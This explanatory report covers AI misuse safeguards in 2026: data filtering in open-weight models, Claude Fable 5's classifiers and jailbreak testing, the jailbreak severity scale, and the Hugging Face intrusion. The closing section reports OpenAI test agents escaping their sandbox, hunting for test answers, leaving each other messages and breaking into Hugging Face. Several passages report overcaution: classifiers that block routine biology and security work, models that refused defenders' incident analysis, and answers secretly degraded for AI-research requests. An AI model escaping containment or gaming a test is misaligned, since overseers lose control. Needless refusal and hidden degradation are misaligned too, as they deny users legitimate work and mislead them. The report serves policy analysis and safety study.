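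The conclusion also depends on which models are chosen for comparison. If one developer releases a dangerous model without testing it, every later developer can cite it as proof that the danger already exists. Comparing an open model with a closed one has a different flaw, because equal scores don't make them equally useful to a criminal. Someone who wants dangerous help from o3 has to get past its safeguards while OpenAI can watch and ban the account, but they can run gpt-oss in private.

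A fixed ceiling would prevent the gradual climb. Developers could compare marginal risks below it, but would not release weights above it merely because a rival had done so. OpenAI's "High" level could serve as this ceiling. However, once a less careful developer had crossed it, people would have only that developer's models to choose from at that level. That drawback seems worth accepting for biological weapons, where one success could kill many people, but less obviously so for abilities that mainly help with common fraud.

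Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach "High". They suggest that developers will need ways to stop users from training a model to do certain tasks.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Developers can harden open language models, as they can biological design tools, by leaving hazardous data out of training. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biological datasets. It found no clear effect from the halving, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full datasets.

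In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data more aggressively. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for the final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which cleared nearly half of them as harmless, so filtering by terms alone had produced many false positives. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

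The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Choosing the longest answer each time would have scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a version of the test that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

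The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Filtering kept working after harmless fine-tuning too, which quickly disabled one of the best alternatives. A clinic that adapts a model to its records could remove a safeguard of that weaker kind by accident.

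However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped, but no defence in the study withstood a combination of further training and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the information for the model can also read it, which limits the extra help the model gives. A company that hosts its own model could even make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for users with trusted access.

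Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that many sources can give a model a tendency to insult people, whereas only a few documents contain precise scientific facts.

Ten thousand steps is not much training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. Getting that data may be the main obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the relatively harmless dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble.

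For this reason, a developer should not publish everything about its filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed, but they criticise developers of leading models who mention filtering without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. A model card could give those details, and the share of harmless documents the filter removed, without giving an attacker the documents.

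### Stronger filters and their side effects

Researchers have since tried to improve on filtering whole documents, often using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, which reduced medical ability by the same amount with less damage to other abilities. Filtering became more effective as models grew. In their largest models, it set back learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

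In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match an unfiltered one. The table shows the results for models with about a billion parameters. An increase in loss means the model got worse.

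| Defence | Medical text needed to undo it, million tokens | Change in loss on general questions | Change in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | +0.03 | +0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 | +0.12 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 | +0.16 | +1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 2.09 | +0.16 | +0.59 |

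Suppression made the defence about 20 times harder to undo than filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on, and filtering alone was very easy to undo. All four defences also harmed the model's performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, much more than its general knowledge. As with protein design models, an average score over all subjects would hide this difference.

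Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with up to three billion parameters without viral proteins and, in the strictest version, without their close relatives. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability cost no more than about $80. Public databases contain many viral protein sequences, so an attacker would not face the shortage of data that may protect a filtered language model.

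### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to leading American models on popular benchmarks. On 23 July British and American government institutes published a joint assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot then released the weights (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results of the assessment, which also covered GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model.

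| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for exploiting browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control, of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a simulated network attack, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes had to switch off the American models' safeguards for the test, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on an undefended network once in ten attempts. A year earlier, gpt-oss had not completed any of its simulated network attacks without hints.

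Kimi K3 shows how much the marginal-risk argument depends on which models are used for comparison. It was clearly better at hacking than other open-weight models, but well behind the closed ones. Moonshot adopted the more lenient comparison, with closed models, in October, when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company had removed hacking-related material from the training data. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the new model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The new model still outperformed its predecessor.

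Moonshot deserves credit for publishing both scores, which let outsiders see what the filtering achieved. But its rule allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed models do. The British institute had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, so the limit would rise almost as fast as the best closed models improve.

Kimi K3 also set off a political dispute. The US government was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of copying American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies responded with a joint letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, according to Ergocun's *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (2026).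 The number soon passed 70 and was above 270 by 3 August. Signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI.

The companies acknowledged that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued against a ban because open models increase competition, give customers control over their data and let many outsiders find flaws. Defenders also need models as capable as the ones attackers use. That same month, the sharing platform Hugging Face used open models to investigate an intrusion after closed ones refused to help.

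The companies compared open models with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison holds for finding flaws but is weaker for fixing them, because people who run a web server want to install a repaired version, while someone who uses a model for crime has good reason to keep the old copy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company did not want to ban open weights as a category. He called models without dangerous abilities "a public good", but wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubted that openness would generally favour defenders. He feared that in biology a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

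Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, computing services or products that work with open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Their positions are closer than the public argument suggested. The signatories support rigorous testing but ask governments to avoid premature restrictions, while Amodei would require testing. The case for testing before an irreversible release is strong, because a developer that finds a serious danger afterwards can do little about it. Amodei's point about biology does not show that open models favour attackers in cybersecurity, where defenders can often fix a flaw within days.

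### Models without refusals on Hugging Face

Models that third parties have altered to no longer refuse requests are already easy to find. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of these "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later put the number at more than 8,000. These are counts of listings, so they do not show how many people use the models, for what purpose, or how capable the models are.

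Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October it removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that others with similar descriptions were still available, and the company did not explain why it had treated them differently.

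Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for making such models, says that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Some users have good reasons to want one, since ordinary models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but objects to offering altered models to everyone. A platform can limit access by removing models that people advertise for attacks. That would not stop a skilled criminal, but it would hinder people who can only download a model that someone else has altered.

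By 11 November, a user on Hugging Face was advertising an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had announced less than three weeks earlier. Removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge it never learned, so Moonshot's data filtering may still limit what this version can do.

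## Claude Fable 5: sorting cybersecurity requests into permitted and blocked

Anthropic runs its Claude models as a service and does not publish their weights, so it can check every request and change the checks after release. On 9 June 2026 it used this control to release one model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strict safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

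The company wanted the public to have the model's abilities outside cybersecurity. It reported in its announcement that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to make changes throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. Most people who want that kind of help have no interest in attacking anyone. But the model was also exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, an ability criminals would have wanted as much as defenders did.

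### What happens to a blocked request

Fable 5's safety classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user sees a notice. This disrupts legitimate users less than a refusal would, because Opus 4.8 can often complete the task. Anthropic reported from early data that this fallback occurred in under 5% of sessions.

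Early tests suggested that the classifiers were hard to bypass. Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one during a brief test.

Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* gives two outside opinions. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tested Fable 5 on real, authorised hacking work and found that it passed every step to Opus 4.8. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, judged by the record of earlier models and expected even lazy attackers to get past the safeguards.

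The filter succeeded partly because it covered so much. A filter that diverted almost all security requests would easily pass O'Reilly's test. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that the filter also diverted his routine incident-response work.

Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on the two models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log each time an employee viewed this data and not to train models on it. Business customers with confidential code still had to accept the storage or use a different model.

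The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the safeguards overeager but defends the release. Its writer argues that users who dislike getting Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions should compare this with getting it in every session, since Anthropic would not have released the model without safeguards. This argument is persuasive for most users, but less so for a biologist, who at launch got Opus 4.8 for most of her work anyway.

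### Biology and AI research

Before Fable 5, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. With Fable 5, it diverted most requests in biology and chemistry, and admitted that this was too broad. Anthropic said it made the change because it worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because models had become better at practical scientific tasks.

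One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. That ability would be useful both to a company developing a gene therapy and to someone trying to design a dangerous virus.

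Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. It said the filter would flag far fewer harmless requests than at launch but would still block some that were very likely harmless.

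Anthropic deployed the same biology safeguards with the next version, Fable 5.1, in September. It judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. That is a good reason for some restriction, but it does not explain why students should lose access to answers found in any textbook. The August update shows that Anthropic could avoid some of that loss within two months.

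Anthropic also restricted help with training advanced language models. At first, Fable 5 gave worse answers to these requests without telling users. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Anthropic gave in late on 10 June and began openly diverting these requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI. A note added to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the damage to trust.

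The critics were right to object to hiding the limit. Hiding it may have made it slightly harder to get around, but users who don't know about a block cannot complain about it or switch to another model. Researchers could also have published results that understated what the model could do.

### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Anthropic's launch announcement described the blocked cybersecurity work only in broad terms. In early July, Anthropic published a much more detailed list that sorts requests into four categories.

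| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware or spyware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding an intrusion, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access to known legitimate users |
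| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The main test is whether a capability helps attackers much more than defenders. Ransomware clearly does, because it lets an attacker encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment, while the hospital has little use for it. Installing patches helps the hospital and gives an attacker almost nothing.

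The test works less well for requests that fall between the clear cases. A security firm that breaks into a bank at the bank's request takes the same steps as a thief. The difference is who is doing it and with whose permission, and a classifier cannot verify that permission from the request. Anthropic therefore blocks this work for everyone using Fable 5 and allows it only through trusted access.

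Anthropic does not apply the test strictly, either. It blocks some techniques that it acknowledges defenders use regularly, such as evading security software to check that the software works, because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. In practice, the company considers both who benefits more and how bad the worst outcome would be.

Anthropic treats searching for flaws separately. It wants Fable 5 to find flaws that many other models can find, because the owner can then repair them and an attacker gains little. It wants to block the discovery of very complex flaws that normally only top experts would notice. But two requests to check a program can look identical even if one program contains a simple flaw and the other a complex one, so the classifiers may be able to tell them apart only once Fable 5 has started to answer.

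The boundary will also move as other models improve. They will find more of the difficult flaws, and Anthropic's rule will then allow Fable to find them too. Wallace and colleagues warned of the same gradual increase with open-weight models.

Fraud, game cheating and theft from cryptocurrency wallets fall outside the four categories. Separate classifiers cover some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider all of them harmful. The list is a good start on a dual-use analysis because it gives specific activities and the reasons for each group. It would be more useful if it also included the legitimate users whom each block affects, as the voice-cloning company did for its defences.

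### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, including many low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. The company made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so a harmful request disguised as a doubtful one should still be blocked.

The margin also gives the company some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets through a request that the classifiers would have blocked as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one kind of dangerous help, and a universal one unlocks a whole range. With a wide margin, a user can get past the precautionary blocks without getting dangerous help.

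Diverting sessions also affects legitimate users, possibly many of them. If Fable 5 handles a million sessions and diverts 5% of them, the top of Anthropic's range, it diverts 50,000. If one session in a thousand is malicious (an invented figure) and the classifiers catch every malicious session, 49,000 of the diverted sessions are legitimate.

- Diverted sessions: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- Malicious sessions: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000
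- Share of diversions that are justified: 1,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2%

The other 49,000 diverted sessions belong to people who did nothing wrong, even though the classifiers missed no malicious sessions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls for Anthropic to reduce diversions to 1% and eventually to 0.1%. The table shows the effect of these reductions if the classifiers still caught every malicious session.

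| Sessions diverted | Diversions per million sessions | Justified, if 1 session in 1,000 is malicious | Justified, if 1 in 10,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

At 0.1%, with one malicious session in a thousand, the classifiers could not make a single mistake. No real classifier will manage that.

Even if only 2% of diverted sessions are malicious, the safeguards may not be too strict. If each needless diversion wastes ten minutes, the 49 that accompany each malicious session waste about eight hours in total. That would be a small loss for preventing an attack on a hospital but a large one for preventing a prank on a school website. The benefit is also reduced because a malicious user still gets whatever help Opus 4.8 will provide.

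The average also doesn't show which users are diverted most often. If security staff account for 2% of sessions and the classifiers divert half of those, security staff will experience a fifth of all diversions, while most other users might never see one.

### The suspension of June 2026

Two days after Fable 5 became available, researchers at Amazon reported a way past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials about the findings on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, also names Amazon's researchers as the source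 of the jailbreak. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks, but would not discuss details.

The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

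At 5:21 p.m. the government sent an order under its export control powers, which let it restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

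Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen the jailbreak technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that nearly all new releases would stop if the government recalled every developer's products over one narrow jailbreak.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the report with the government and Amazon. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5, which became available again on 1 July.

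Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure covers only that technique and does not show how well the classifier blocks others. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so readers could see how much the change improved security but not how much it disrupted programmers' work. Wittmann and colleagues' report on their updated DNA screening software has the same gap.

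### Was the suspension justified?

Officials explained their reasons to Axios only anonymously. They considered models at the level of Mythos a threat to national security, and one source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". By this account, the government would not have acted if the company had promptly fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as an isolated case. An official added that other companies' models were not at the level of Mythos. This partly answers Anthropic's claim that the government's standard would stop the whole industry, because at least for now it would stop only the strongest models.

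The government also had a reasonable worry that did not depend on the details of Amazon's report. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using its exceptional hacking skills. Researchers at one company had found a gap in those safeguards within two days, so there might be other gaps.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report and thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask, and that AI models need to be able to answer them. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Anthropic had chosen her to read the report, but she was one of the few outsiders to comment after seeing the evidence.

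Anthropic's later tests support her. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this too. An attacker would therefore have gained little from the jailbreak. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but outsiders with the report could repeat them.

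Even so, Anthropic played down the finding somewhat. Its 12 June statement did not mention the exploit code. It later described the whole finding as a borderline case within the safety margin, although its own list puts writing exploits under high-risk dual use. A demonstration may fall short of a working attack, a distinction Anthropic later made explicit. If it had published the four categories at launch, officials would at least have had a written standard for judging Amazon's report.

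The form of the order is harder to defend. Export controls separate people by nationality, which is a very weak indicator of whether they intend to misuse a model. As written, the order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a security team in an allied country. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users had already passed Anthropic's checks and did not need a jailbreak.

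The retrained classifier may not have achieved much, because it sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. By Anthropic's own evidence, the change hindered attackers very little and diverted more of programmers' work. It makes more sense if the technique could have led to more dangerous help later, but nobody has published evidence that it could.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old safeguards, which were in place when officials issued the order, and the new ones. Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection.

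Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, based on technical evidence and with clear reasons given.

### A scale for jailbreaks

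The dispute arose partly because there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft it published in July rates each jailbreak on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and the rating depends on four axes.

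| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could get the same help from existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes many attempts and skill with language models | It works almost at once, with little skill |
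| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | The technique is public or obvious |

The scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. People can then raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

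Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw when it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, because no other tool was known to find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, since every scanner detects it.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, capability gain was zero because weaker models could do the same work. The jailbreak would therefore be rated CJS-0, even though Moussouris found it easy. That rating would have given officials a reason not to act if they had accepted the comparison with other models, which is a big assumption. A developer can make its own jailbreaks look harmless by choosing a generous comparison, so someone independent should choose the models and run the tests.

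The scale also rates findings one at a time, but officials may care more about what one quick discovery implies about the rest of the safeguards. The draft partly addresses this by letting people raise the level when several jailbreaks work together. The draft does not help a developer decide how many legitimate users to block in response to a jailbreak. A severe jailbreak may justify a drastic repair, but a developer that diverts thousands of programmers to stop a CJS-0 jailbreak should have to explain why.

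### The September system card

On 1 September Anthropic published a system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are again two forms of one model. One test in the card shows why the company still thought the safeguards were necessary. Researchers gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into exploits. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. The test left out some of the browser's protections, so the exploits might not have worked against an ordinary user.

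The card describes a two-stage filter. In the first stage, a probe checks all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. The probe is a small program that reads the numbers inside Claude as it processes a conversation. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the filter uses both results to determine whether to block them. SC Media reported the same design for Fable 5 in June.

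Using two stages lets Anthropic run the slower check on only a small part of its traffic. The second model reviews only the conversations that the probe flags, so the probe has to flag generously to avoid missing harmful ones. The second model then clears the harmless cases. Anthropic trained the second model on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that other AI systems had generated, with an emphasis on long tasks in which Claude works by itself.

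Under the most important policy change, Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Source code is the human-readable text that programmers write, and compiling turns it into instructions for a machine. Anthropic reasons that a program's owner usually has the source code, while an attacker often has only the compiled version.

This rule is easier to apply than one based on how hard a flaw is to find, because a filter can detect what kind of code the user has supplied. But the kind of code is only a rough guide to who is asking. Attackers can also read open-source code, and a hospital may have only the compiled software for an old scanner whose maker has gone out of business. If source code contains a flaw that only Fable can find, the September rule allows the search, but the July list classed it as high-risk.

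Anthropic compared how often the safeguards of different models blocked several kinds of exchange.

| Kind of exchange | Fable 5.1's block rate |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, covering prohibited and high-risk dual use | Highest possible score on the test |
| Searching for flaws in source code | Lower than Fable 5's, and about the same as Opus 5's |
| Defensive coding | Much lower than Fable 5's, but higher than those of Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 |

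For compiled programs, the comparison showed that Sonnet 5's looser safeguards failed to block some of the searches Anthropic wanted to stop.

To measure mistaken blocks in defensive coding, Anthropic took real conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. If that language model mistook a harmless conversation for a suspicious one, blocking it would not count as a mistake. People who use Fable for difficult security work may also make different requests from those in the sample. The results are good evidence that the filter improved, but weaker evidence of how often it obstructs professionals.

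In July, Anthropic used "false positive" for any harmless request that the classifiers block, including those in the safety margin. In the September card, the term means a use that the classifiers are not intended to block, which could leave out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. The card reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but also a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable. A security team deciding whether to use Fable 5.1 needs to know how often the classifiers block harmless requests, whether intentionally or not.

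The new safeguards resisted attack about as well as the old ones. Anthropic tested them with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per session, and hired outside testers. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got one in four sessions, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

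The security company Gray Swan asked 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and its automated attacker got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. In a separate test on code with known flaws, the attacker could get Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes demonstrate them, which Anthropic now permits. The test produced no working exploits.

These tests do not rule out a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. But publishing the hours, requests and partial successes makes the card much more useful than a statement that the model is safe. Anthropic also lists corrections to its cards, so readers can see what changed. On 25 June, it changed a summary in the June card to rate the risk of harm from the model's own conduct as "very low" instead of "low", to match a later section.

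### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, cybersecurity made up about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

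Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for help with authorised penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers the blocked biology requests. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme for each field.

Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, it has built a better classifier instead of just moving the threshold, and most legitimate users have benefited without any loss of security. In the example of a million sessions, reducing 50,000 diversions by 55% would leave 22,500. The 1,000 malicious sessions would then make up 4.4% of diversions instead of 2%, so more than 95% of diverted users would still be innocent.

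Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the releases will wait until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly.

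A more capable model gives attackers more to gain from a jailbreak, so the pause does not necessarily mean that Fable 5.2's safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic could have released such a model with a still wider safety margin, as it did with Fable 5.1. That would have mostly burdened security staff and biologists, whereas a pause makes everyone wait.

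## The Hugging Face intrusion: defenders refused by safeguards

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the sharing platform Hugging Face. The company's staff tried to use leading commercial models to work out what the intruder had done, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the analysis. The staff finished it with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, running on their own computers. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out after escaping from a test.

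### How the models got out

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model could hack. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the test, ExploitGym, has 898 problems based on real software flaws, each requiring a model to write working attack code. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to see the models' full ability. The models could download software packages through a service called Artifactory but were not supposed to reach the open internet. They found a previously unknown flaw in the service, got online on 8 July and searched for the test's answers.

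According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They used login credentials they had found online and flaws in how Hugging Face processed uploaded datasets. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

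OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory by the time OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the messages or understand their significance. With a shared record of what each team had seen, they might have kept the tests off for longer.

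### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face wanted to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had to submit real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

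The disclosure did not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, which its author drafted with Claude, names the same two. Citing Hugging Face's timeline, it reports that they refused a large part of the work, but not all. Neither article names an OpenAI product that refused. Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 when a request is blocked, but this helps the user only if Opus answers.

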